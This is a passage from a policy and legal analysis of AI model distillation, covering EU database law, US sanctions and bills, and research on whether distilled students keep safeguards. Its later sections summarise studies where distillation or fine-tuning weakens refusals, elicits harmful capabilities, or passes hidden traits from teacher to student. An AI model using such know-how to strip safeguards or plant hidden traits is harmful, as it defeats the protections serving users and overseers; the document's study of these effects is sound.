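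Leistner's suggestion is stronger, because presentation is a separate kind of investment. But in *CV-Online*, the Court described presentation as arranging materials systematically and organising access to each of them. Training makes individual items harder to reach, since nobody can look up a particular page from the training data in a weights file.

Finding, cleaning and checking a training dataset are investments that qualify for the database right. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) says that training datasets may attract this protection, but that the distinction between creating and obtaining data may cause problems for synthetic data and labels written by models. It expects developers to protect weights mainly through trade secrets and contract. The right in a training dataset is of little use against distillation, because a distiller never sees the dataset.

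A distiller may have a better claim to the database right than the model's developer. A French company that collected ten million answers from an American model, discarded the bad ones and verified the rest would have invested in selecting and checking a fixed collection. It could hold a database right in its distillation set, unless a court decided that it had created the answers by commissioning them.

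### A share of what

In *Apis v Lakorda* (2009), a dispute between two Bulgarian publishers of legal databases, the European Court of Justice confirmed that a court compares the volume taken with the size of the database it came from, not with the size of the taker's own collection. In the Dublin example, the source database held a million records.

A model has no comparable total. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{4000}$ possible texts of 800 tokens. Most are nonsense, but nobody can count the sensible ones. Even the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba campaign are effectively zero as a share of any such total.

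The provider could propose a smaller denominator, such as all the answers its model gave that year. If it gave 100 billion, the Alibaba campaign took 0.03%, and that percentage would fall as the provider won more customers, even though the harm stayed the same. Or the court could treat mathematics as a separate module. In *Apis* the Court allowed this for part of a larger collection, but only if the part is itself a protected database, and "mathematics" in a language model has no boundary or list of contents.

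A claim that the extracted answers are a qualitatively substantial part of the database doesn't depend on the percentage taken. The provider would instead have to show that it spent a large sum on obtaining or checking those particular answers, separately from the cost of generating them, which the provider of an ordinary chatbot probably can't do.

### Whether learning transfers contents

*Apis* is more helpful to providers on extraction. The Court held that extraction happens when someone stores materials from a protected database on another medium, even temporarily, and that the purpose doesn't matter. Reorganising or modifying the materials is no defence. If a model's answers were the contents of a protected database, a distiller would extract them by saving them to disk, before any training began.

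If the database's contents were the teacher model's weights, distillation would not transfer them in the ordinary sense, because the student's weights are different. The provider might reply that the student holds the teacher's knowledge in a modified form. Courts already disagree about a related point in copyright law (Hacker 2026, *AI in EU Law*). In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that a model's parameters contained reproductions of song lyrics it had memorised. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court held that an image model that stored none of Getty's photographs was not an infringing copy.

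Even the Munich ruling concerned identifiable texts that the model could reproduce. A student model that has memorised 50,000 chemical records might contain those records in the same sense, but if it has instead become better at algebra, it is hard to see which items it has taken from the teacher.

This is the main reason winning the argument over weights would do little for a provider worried about distillation. It would help against someone who steals or leaks the weights file. It could also help the developer of an open-weight model enforce its licence against third parties, because, as the Wolters Kluwer post explains, an altered version might still use a substantial part of the original.

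*Apis* offers a useful approach to proof. The plaintiff found its own editor's notes and cross-references in its rival's product. The Court allowed judges to treat such matches as evidence of copying unless something else explains them, such as both publishers having used the same source. The same reasoning would apply to a watermark or an unusual shared mistake, but it would only help prove extraction that the law already forbids.

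### Who can hold the right

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies, so Article 11 excludes them from the database right. The EU can extend the right to databases made in another country through an agreement with that country, but it has none with the United States.

A Californian provider would not gain the database right by assigning its rights in a finished model to an Irish subsidiary, even though Article 11 refers to "makers or rightholders". The Directive defines the maker as whoever takes the initiative and the risk of investing, and excludes subcontractors. The subsidiary would have taken neither the initiative nor the risk, and its parent had no database right to assign. A subsidiary that financed and built its own collection in Ireland would be in a much better position.

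Mistral, which is based in Paris, could satisfy Article 11, though its models would fail the other conditions for the same reasons as Claude. Another obstacle is that if a company in Hangzhou saves Mistral's answers on a server there, the extraction arguably takes place in China, where the EU right doesn't apply. The right might apply if the company sells the resulting model in Europe. In *Football Dataco v Sportradar*, summarised in IPPT's *Database Rights*, the Court held that sending data from one EU country to users in another can be re-utilisation in the users' country if the sender targets the public there. But the seller must be sending the database's contents, and a student model's new answers probably don't count as those.

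### A reference collection behind a chatbot

The result changes if the Dublin company lets customers query its million chemical records through a chatbot. When a customer asks how to store a solvent, software finds the right record and a language model uses it to write an answer. The records are independent, and the software can retrieve each one individually. The company obtained and verified them, it is based in the EU, and the size of the collection is known. Chambers adds that a structured store of embeddings might also qualify.

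A competitor who asks about every chemical in turn could therefore infringe the right. The chatbot's rewording doesn't prevent a finding of extraction, though the company would have to show that the answers carried over the contents of its records. A court could misjudge how much was extracted if it counted queries, because a hundred thousand questions about one solvent would yield a single record, while one request for a table might yield fifty.

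The right would not cover everything the chatbot does. If the competitor collected 3,000 answers to teach a model to explain safety rules clearly, it would use at most 0.3% of the records, assuming one record per answer. The clear explanations would come from the language model. The competitor could also collect the same facts from public sources, since the right does not give the company ownership of the facts.

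Another defence comes from a 2019 EU copyright directive, which lets people copy lawfully accessible material for text and data mining, meaning large-scale automated analysis. Chambers explains that this exception may cover commercial AI development unless the rightholder has expressly reserved its rights. The Dublin company should therefore publish a machine-readable reservation and include one in its terms. Even without a reservation, a competitor using 500 false accounts would struggle to claim lawful access. As of September 2026, the Court of Justice had not yet decided in *Like Company v Google Ireland* whether the exception covers training language models.

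### Why contract can be freer without the right

A provider without a database right can have more freedom to restrict extraction by contract. PR Aviation ran a website for comparing and booking low-cost flights, and it collected some of its data automatically from Ryanair's site. Visitors to Ryanair's site had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes. A Dutch appeals court found that Ryanair had not made the investment needed for a database right. PR Aviation then relied on Articles 8 and 15 of the Database Directive, which prevent a database maker from using a contract to take away a lawful user's freedoms.

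In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the CJEU held that these articles apply only to databases that the Directive protects. Ryanair's flight data was outside the Directive, so the Directive did not prevent Ryanair from restricting its use by contract, and only national law could limit those restrictions. PR Aviation objected that this left the owner of an unprotected database freer to restrict its use than the owner of a protected one. The Court answered that protection is still valuable because it applies automatically, without a contract.

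If Claude's answers were a protected database, a customer who paid under its own name and collected 1,000 of them would have taken an insubstantial part. Article 8 would let the customer use them for any purpose, presumably including training, and Article 15 would void the no-training clause to that extent. The customer would still have to avoid harming the normal exploitation of the database, but a project the size of s1 would hardly cause such harm. Claude's answers are probably unprotected, however, so Article 15 probably does not void the clause, though competition and consumer law may still limit it.

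A database right would bind a stranger who bought the logs, which a contract can't do, but it would leave small collections alone.

### What a cumulative rule for models would need

A legislature could write a new rule that applies the idea behind Article 7(5) to models. It would have to drop the distinction between obtaining and creating, since a model's answers are always created. But that distinction is a safeguard. It kept the racing board from controlling information that competitors had no other way to get, since only the board could issue its official list. A right over a model's answers would be less dangerous in one respect, because other models can solve the same equations, but it would also extend to almost every subject, which makes it more dangerous.

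The rule could limit this danger by forbidding only a particular use of the answers, such as systematically collecting them to train a competing model without permission. People could still quote, publish and build on individual answers.

It would also need a replacement for the substantial part. One option is to measure the result, as the share of the gap between student and teacher that the training closed:

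$$\frac{S_{\text{after}}-S_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{teacher}}-S_{\text{before}}}$$

By this measure, the s1 student model closed 70% of the gap on the AIME with 1,000 examples. A rule based on this measure would treat a small academic project as a major taking. It would also give different results for the same answers, depending on the student model and the test, and a developer couldn't know beforehand whether it would break the law.

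Volume is a cruder measure of harm but a more practical legal limit. A threshold of a million exchanges would cover MiniMax, Moonshot and the Alibaba campaign, but not the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek or s1, which falls far below the threshold. Lowering it to 100,000 would cover DeepSeek but also more universities and evaluators, unless the rule exempted them. No practical threshold would cover the few thousand examples needed to distill a narrow skill.

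The German cases suggest how to count repeated extractions. The rule should add up everything collected by accounts under common control, including answers bought from a reseller by someone who knew where they came from, but it should not combine unrelated customers. A provider should be able to go to court before the total reaches the threshold if the collection is clearly heading there. Otherwise, the provider might get an order only after the student model's weights are public.

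Customers would need something like Article 8, which lets them use small amounts whatever their contract says. It should cover research, safety testing and compatibility testing, since these can involve many similar queries. But providers would lose some of their current power to restrict use by contract in exchange, and those most worried about small datasets might prefer to keep it.

Under the test of harm from *CV-Online*, the provider would have to show that the copying threatened its ability to recover its investment, and a court would weigh that harm against the benefit of a cheaper or more open competitor. Protection should also last far less than the database right's 15 years. Leading models are out of date within a year or two, so protection for about that long would cover most of the period in which copying reduces the provider's sales.

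Such a rule seems unlikely to encourage anyone to build better models. The European Commission evaluated the database right in 2005 and 2018 and found no clear evidence that it had increased the production of databases. AI companies were already spending very large sums on new models when distillation was largely unregulated.

A rule that protected only American or European providers would encourage other countries to exclude those providers in return, much as Article 11 now excludes American database makers. A rule that protected providers from any country would let DeepSeek or Alibaba sue a Western company that distilled their models. If the rule covered any online service, AI developers would also face claims from websites whose data they collect for training, often through millions of small requests.

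## What governments have done and proposed

The US government has concentrated on foreign companies that collect a model's answers under false identities, using a White House memorandum, public accusations and bills in Congress. It has not tried to create a right over the answers themselves. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported that by mid-October the government had not put any company on its main trade blacklist for distillation. It does not appear to have done so since.

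### The April memorandum

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on "adversarial distillation", its term for unauthorised, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. The memorandum went to the heads of federal departments and agencies (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*), so it places no duties on AI companies or distillers.

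Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the memorandum's main commitments. The administration will tell American AI companies which foreign actors are distilling their models and how, help the companies coordinate, and work with them on best practices. It will also "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. Only this last commitment could penalize distillers, and it is the vaguest. In *AI Distillation Attacks: Executive and Congressional Action Can Go Further*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, criticizes the memorandum for not naming the legal powers the government would use.

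The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In July a senior White House official publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends defences to AI companies, cloud platforms and aggregators, but following it is voluntary.

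### Two bills in Congress

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0.

The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to determine which companies from "countries of concern" had carried out "model extraction attacks", and which services had sold them access through fraudulent accounts. The department would report to Congress 30 days later and update its findings every year for three years. The bill would also create a public list of attackers and a confidential channel for companies to pass information to the government.

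A committee of officials would then vote on adding the attackers, and some of the companies they own, to the Entity List. The list names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled American goods, software or technology without a licence. The president could also choose to freeze an attacker's property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

Just Security values the reports as well as the penalties, because the reports would have to examine how much each laboratory relied on distillation. The bill would protect only closed-source, American-owned models, so it would not cover Mistral's models or American models whose weights are published.

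The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would lead to $35 million in spending through 2031. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Just Security wrote that the bill might become part of the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) reports that by 15 October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

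A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is much milder. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-weight developers rely on. Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the bill, worries that China can stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of what they spend.

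### The November chip rule

The most forceful recent measure is a rule on the sale of advanced AI chips to data centres abroad, which the Commerce Department announced on 16 November. Its main provisions do not mention distillation. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule adds restrictions for countries under American arms embargoes, including China, and requires new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chip exporters and data centres must check who owns their customers. The aim is to stop companies based in countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips, wherever those chips are.

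The rule took effect on 19 November. A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

### What the main proposals recommend

Four American proposals differ on how far the government should go. IAPS published *AI Distillation Attacks: The Case for Targeted Government Intervention* in March 2026 and extended its argument after the April memorandum. Just Security proposes penalties that increase in stages. In the commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj proposes targeting fraudulent access. Toner told the Senate that distillation is one threat among several and that measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good.

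| | Sharing between AI companies | Sanctions and trade listings | Distillation as trade secret theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Study the legal barriers, then remove them if necessary | Use the Entity List and consider further sanctions | Declare it so by statute |
| Just Security | Official guidance now, a statutory exemption later | Escalate in three phases | Don't start with this |
| Sokhansanj | A targeted exemption | One possible tool, better for punishing than preventing | Opposed |
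| Toner | Guidance from the Justice Department | Recommends none | Might apply if a distiller recreates training data |

They come closest to agreement on letting companies share information.

### Cover for sharing information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from competition law when they exchange information about cyber threats. This exemption was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended it until 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

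Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the cyber threat-sharing law through 2035 as part of the defence bill, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Renewal has been delayed because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't accept a long renewal without a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

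Renewal would not settle whether the exception covers distillation. The Act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, such as that of a customer who pays under its own name and trains a rival model. Using tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts is easier to describe as a cyber threat. AI companies already share some information under the Act, but Toner has heard in private conversations that their lawyers advise them to limit what they share.

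Without the exception, a court would probably apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Just Security thinks narrow sharing would survive this test, but a company's lawyers would have to consider each case separately, and the distiller could open new accounts in the meantime. It cites a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that competition law should not be a roadblock to sharing cybersecurity information. Congress wrote this principle into law a year later. A similar statement on distillation would not need a vote in Congress, so it is probably the quickest useful step the government could take.

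Such a statement should cover account details, internet addresses and prompt templates, but not prices, terms of service or joint decisions about whom to serve. Otherwise the largest AI companies could use meetings about distillation to agree on terms that keep out smaller rivals.

### Sanctions in stages

The Commerce Department can add a company to the Entity List without going to court. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. A proposal in Just Security is to list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax first, and normally refuse licences to supply them.

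If that failed, the president would issue an order under IEEPA. American cloud companies could no longer sell the three laboratories computing power for training, and the government would freeze the property of individual executives, engineers and reseller operators who took part in the campaigns. As a last step, it would block the laboratories themselves and threaten foreign cloud companies that continued to serve them. At each stage, the government would say what a company had to do to get the penalties lifted, such as closing its fraudulent accounts.

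The Entity List is easy to get around. Risk consultancy Kharon found that some Chinese technology companies had set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. A Commerce Department rule extends a listing to any company at least half owned by listed ones, but the United States suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. A property freeze covers such subsidiaries automatically.

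IAPS would also consider using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. The law, first used in February 2026, requires the president to impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. It also covers people who gave the thieves significant support, so it could be used against resellers. But the law applies only to trade secrets, and IAPS acknowledges that treating a model's collected answers as a trade secret would be a new interpretation.

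### Treating distillation as espionage

The Economic Espionage Act makes stealing trade secrets a crime, with up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. In her testimony, Toner mentioned the first conviction under it on AI-related charges. In January 2026 a jury found Linwei Ding guilty of taking confidential files, many of them about AI chips, while working at Google. Distillation differs from Ding's case because a distiller collects answers that the provider sells, while Ding copied documents that Google kept from the public.

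IAPS wants Congress to remove this difficulty. Its amendment to the House bill would "deem" every company the Commerce Department identified as a distiller to have taken part in significant trade secret theft. The government could then use the 2022 sanctions without showing that the answers contained a trade secret.

That would be convenient for the government, but it would use a definition to settle one of the hardest questions in this area of law. Sokhansanj expects the definition to spread from sanctions to private lawsuits, where AI companies could use it against ordinary competitors. Just Security also prefers other tools, because the trade secret theory is unsettled and the 2022 sanctions would largely duplicate its own plan.

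In 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, recommended that Congress make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms of service. This would avoid the argument about trade secrets, but it would let each provider decide what is criminal by editing its terms. The Supreme Court raised a similar concern in *Van Buren*.

### Would penalties change behaviour?

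A penalty deters a company only if stopping makes the penalty less likely. Let $B$ be what distillation is worth to the company and $L$ what the penalty would cost it. Let $q_1$ be the chance of the penalty if the company continues, and $q_0$ the chance if it stops. A company that cares only about money stops when

$$(q_1-q_0)\,L>B$$

Suppose distillation is worth $50 million to a company and sanctions would cost it $200 million. If the chance of sanctions is 60% if it continues and 50% if it stops, stopping saves an expected $20 million, so the company continues. If stopping instead reduces the chance to 10%, it saves an expected $100 million, so the company stops, even though the penalty is the same size.

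Z.AI's history fits the first case. The Commerce Department put the company, also known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. US agencies say it later distilled American models. The listing did not prevent this, but it was not designed to, since Z.AI could not have got off the list by giving up distillation.

The November chip rule has a similar weakness as a deterrent. It applies to companies based on where they are headquartered, so a Chinese laboratory gains nothing under it by closing its fraudulent accounts. The rule also reduces the government's leverage, because Moonshot has less to fear from being added to the Entity List if it has already lost its overseas chips. Frozen property and lost foreign customers would still be a threat.

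The government also has to convince Chinese companies that it will follow through on penalties for distillation. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on selling some advanced chips to Chinese buyers, and it had already suspended the rule on subsidiaries for a trade deal. A laboratory could reasonably expect the next deal to remove a penalty for distillation too.

China's commerce ministry has promised unspecified "resolute countermeasures" if the United States uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to Chen and Li. Because American AI laboratories do little business in China, Just Security expects Beijing to restrict exports of critical minerals, as it has done before. The United States has very little capacity to separate heavy rare earths, so such restrictions could harm carmakers and other manufacturers outside the AI industry.

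The evidence is better that distillers are having a harder time getting answers. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. The Business Times reports that, according to one person familiar with the matter, increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. That account describes a company that was still trying to get answers but couldn't get what it wanted. It is one anonymous account of one delay, however, and Z.AI did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November.

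Sanctions may work better against resellers. A reseller needs payment services, cloud accounts and customers abroad, and can lose all of them quickly. Some resellers operate outside China, in countries that might cooperate with the United States. New resellers would probably replace any that were sanctioned, but at a higher cost.

### What open-weight developers and researchers could lose

An Entity List addition restricts what people send to a company, so it would not by itself stop an American start-up from downloading Qwen or Kimi. Freezing a developer's property could stop such downloads, and Just Security says it would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models under permissive licences. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked their government not to cut off access to such models, according to Chen and Li. The Treasury could issue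 a general licence that lets people keep using weights already published, but a cautious company might switch models anyway. American cloud companies would have to screen customers for links to the listed laboratories, and some of that cost would reach small developers.

IAPS proposes barring federal agencies from using listed companies' models "directly or indirectly", with exemptions for national security and research. A contractor that had fine-tuned a Qwen model to sort documents could lose its government work, even if nobody had shown that this version of Qwen was trained on Claude's outputs.

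Safety researchers need to test Chinese models and sometimes to discuss the results with the people who built them. Just Security therefore proposes a narrow exception for talks about AI safety and risk.

Sharing information burdens researchers less, unless a mistaken indicator leads several companies to bar them at once. The espionage approach could harm them the most. IAPS's amendment would cover only foreign companies that the Commerce Department had identified, but the crime Jensen proposes would, as described, apply to anyone. A doctoral student in the United States who trained a small model on Claude's answers and published the weights could be prosecuted for breaking a clause that a civil court might refuse to enforce.

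Who is covered therefore depends on how Congress or NIST defines the offence. The AI Cyber Defense Act covers any foreign person or organisation based in one of its four countries, which would include the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who openly distilled o1. Sokhansanj's approach, which looks for false identities and attempts to evade bans, would not cover such researchers if they had used honest accounts. It would also leave a provider with only its contract to enforce against a large competitor that paid under its own name.

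## What the defences can do about the spread of dangerous capabilities

Providers and governments also defend their measures against distillation on safety grounds. Their argument, most of which Anthropic made in its February 2026 disclosure, goes like this:

1. Distillation gives a student model a dangerous capability that its teacher has, such as skill at cyberattacks.
2. The student lacks the teacher's safeguards.
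3. The student's developer publishes its weights, or a government uses it for military purposes or surveillance.
4. Blocking the distillation would have prevented this, or at least delayed it.

### What a student gains

Student models learn narrow skills well. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), five commercial models estimated how much attention readers would give each sentence of a document. An open-weight student with 8 billion parameters, trained on their combined estimates, did about as well as the best single commercial model.

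Harder and broader skills are more difficult to transfer. Allouah and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter student model on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. It scored 52–55% on grade-school problems, compared with 3% when trained only on questions and final answers. On competition problems it scored 12–16%, compared with 11%. In *ActionOPD* (2026), students trained to act as software agents improved by an average of 3.3 to 6.9 points on tests outside their training.

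The student model's size also matters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

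GPQA consists of difficult science questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. The smallest student came fairly close to R1 on MATH but did little better than chance on GPQA. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer with a tenth of a leading company's computing power could use distillation to narrow the gap several times over, though probably not to close it. Distillation saves more for a developer that wants only a few skills.

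Distillation may also work mainly by making a student more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), at most an eighth of small students' improvement came from problems they had never solved in repeated attempts. Those students practised on their own attempts under a teacher's guidance. Javaheri and colleagues' students trained on teachers' text instead, and they did become able to solve more problems.

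### The student developer's own work

A large developer still has most of its work to do after collecting the answers. According to Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the teacher's answers mostly serve to start off a model's reasoning, and a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning follows. Beren (2026) agrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, noting that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no starter examples, which was less efficient but worked. Beren, who works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils other models, therefore doubts that losing access to American models would hamper Chinese developers much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for large technology companies with plenty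 of their own data.

This is less reassuring about dangerous capabilities than about general progress. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a model is new to a field where American models are far ahead, and a new dangerous capability could well fall in such a field.

American officials have probably overstated the role of the newest teacher models in saying that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*), 37 days after Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic had Fable switched off for more than two weeks of that time. Moonshot could have used some of Fable 5's answers late in training, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher.

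Nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's overall ability comes from American ones. According to AsiaOne, a US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Toner told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor. The evidence on student models fits Toner's view better, since distillation can supply a particular skill quickly but leaves the developer to do most of the training.

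### Why DeepSeek made so few exchanges

Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, far fewer than to Moonshot or MiniMax. Sokhansanj finds this puzzling because DeepSeek is among China's strongest developers, and suggests that its distillation may have been closer to ordinary industry practice. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls the likely effect on DeepSeek's next model negligible.

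There are other explanations. Anthropic could count only the exchanges with Claude that it managed to link to DeepSeek, and OpenAI also accuses DeepSeek of distilling its models. Even a small number of exchanges can be valuable if the distiller chooses them well, as the s1 team did.

DeepSeek may also have needed less help. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, aiproem cites people in the industry who say that DeepSeek releases a base model near the frontier and other Chinese companies close the remaining gap with further training. If so, the companies that distil most may be the ones furthest behind, and a large number of exchanges would be a sign of weakness.

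The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how good the student model will be. By December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had become the leading Chinese model, yet Anthropic attributed nearly four times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to Moonshot, and more than eight times as many to operators linked to Alibaba.

### Whether safeguards survive

A distiller does not get the filters that run on the provider's servers, and its training data will include the copied model's refusals only if it asks that model for dangerous help. Distillation can also weaken any safety training the student model already had.

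*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models before and after distillation from DeepSeek. After distillation, the models generally refused fewer risky questions, especially ones about discrimination. Two Qwen models also gave harmful answers more often, although some of the other models did so less often.

Distillation can make a student model more willing to comply with harmful requests even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports this effect in students trained on harmless tasks, which also became better at those tasks. The problem also occurs outside distillation. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a substantial rise in harmful answers after Llama and Qwen models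 were trained on an ordinary set of instructions.

A distiller may find it difficult to copy the teacher's caution. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that became less safe after training on a teacher's safe refusals. One suggested explanation is that they learned the wording of the refusals but not the reasons for them. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), however, a student distilled from R1 improved by 25.3% on safety after training on another model's safe answers, but all the students trained across models in this way became worse at reasoning.

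Distillation can also strengthen one safeguard while weakening another. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), a distilled model leaked private information in 5% of cases in one test, compared with 22% for the ordinary version, but it produced stereotypes about twice as often on harmless prompts.

Anthropic's prediction that students are unlikely to retain a teacher's safeguards is therefore reasonable, though all these students were far smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A student's developer could add safety training afterwards. But if the developer publishes the weights, even perfectly copied refusals would offer limited protection, because anyone could train the model to stop refusing. Good refusals still matter on a hosted service, where users can't change the model.

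A provider's refusals also give incomplete protection. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that training on harmless-looking answers can increase a student model's harmful abilities.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student model can sometimes pick up its teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on the numbers sometimes named cats as its favourite animal.

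This effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). If safety worked the same way, a student with its teacher's base model might inherit caution, or a hidden flaw, from the teacher's algebra solutions. A Chinese developer that trains Qwen on Claude's answers doesn't meet this condition, but a company that distils its own models often does, as does someone who trains one version of Kimi on another's answers.

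The effect is also unpredictable. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can acquire both the teacher's trait and related ones, so a test for one trait may miss the others. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites research in which the traits can disappear when the student gets a different system prompt from the one used in training. As its title suggests, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that changes only small adapters added to the model. Subliminal learning is so far a minor concern for distillation between rival companies.

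### Open release and military use

The Chinese companies accused of distillation have published the weights of many of their models, so the risk of open release is real. Military interest is also well documented. IAPS cites a review of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which found interest in using AI, including DeepSeek's models. Wildeford and Bearman cite another analysis, which reported that Russian military developers had adapted Qwen and DeepSeek models for use in Ukraine on computers without internet access.

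None of this shows that the useful abilities came from American models. The Chinese requests predate the release of R1. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, finds documented state use of DeepSeek and Qwen but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. It also warns that the route it diagrams from American models' answers to state systems has not been traced for every model, and that similar benchmark scores don't establish that distillation caused a model's improvement.

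### What a few months are worth

Even the strongest defences can only delay a capable developer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, meaning that a public proprietary model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. Epoch AI puts the average lag of all Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 at seven months.

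The choice of tests affects such estimates. In late October the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis added more realistic engineering tasks and non-public questions to its index. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro now scores 47 and the leading Claude model 65. A Kimi model that had ranked fourth under the old tests fell sharply under the new ones.

To estimate how much delay the defences could add, suppose distillation multiplies a developer's effective computing power by $k$, and that this power grows by a factor of $g$ each year. If defences reduce the multiplier to $k'$, they delay the developer by

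$$d=12\,\frac{\ln(k/k')}{\ln g}$$

months. Epoch AI's "several-fold" gain might mean a $k$ of 3. If $g$ is 10, which is an assumption, blocking distillation completely ($k'=1$) would cause a delay of nearly six months. Imperfect defences that reduce the multiplier from 3 to 2 would add about two.

Suppose a new model can find flaws in widely used software, and defenders start repairing them the day the model is released. Without defences against distillation, an open-weight model with the same ability comes out three months later. Imperfect defences extend the delay to five months, and completely effective ones extend it to nine. The table shows the share of systems still exposed when the open-weight model comes out in each case.

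| How fast defenders work | After 3 months | After 5 months | After 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fix half the remaining systems every 2 months | 35% | 18% | 4% |
| They fix half the remaining systems every 2 years | 92% | 87% | 77% |

Two extra months would halve the number of exposed systems among products that are updated quickly, such as web browsers. They would make little difference to old hospital equipment or factory controls. A delay therefore helps most if the provider warns defenders early and they have the staff to act.

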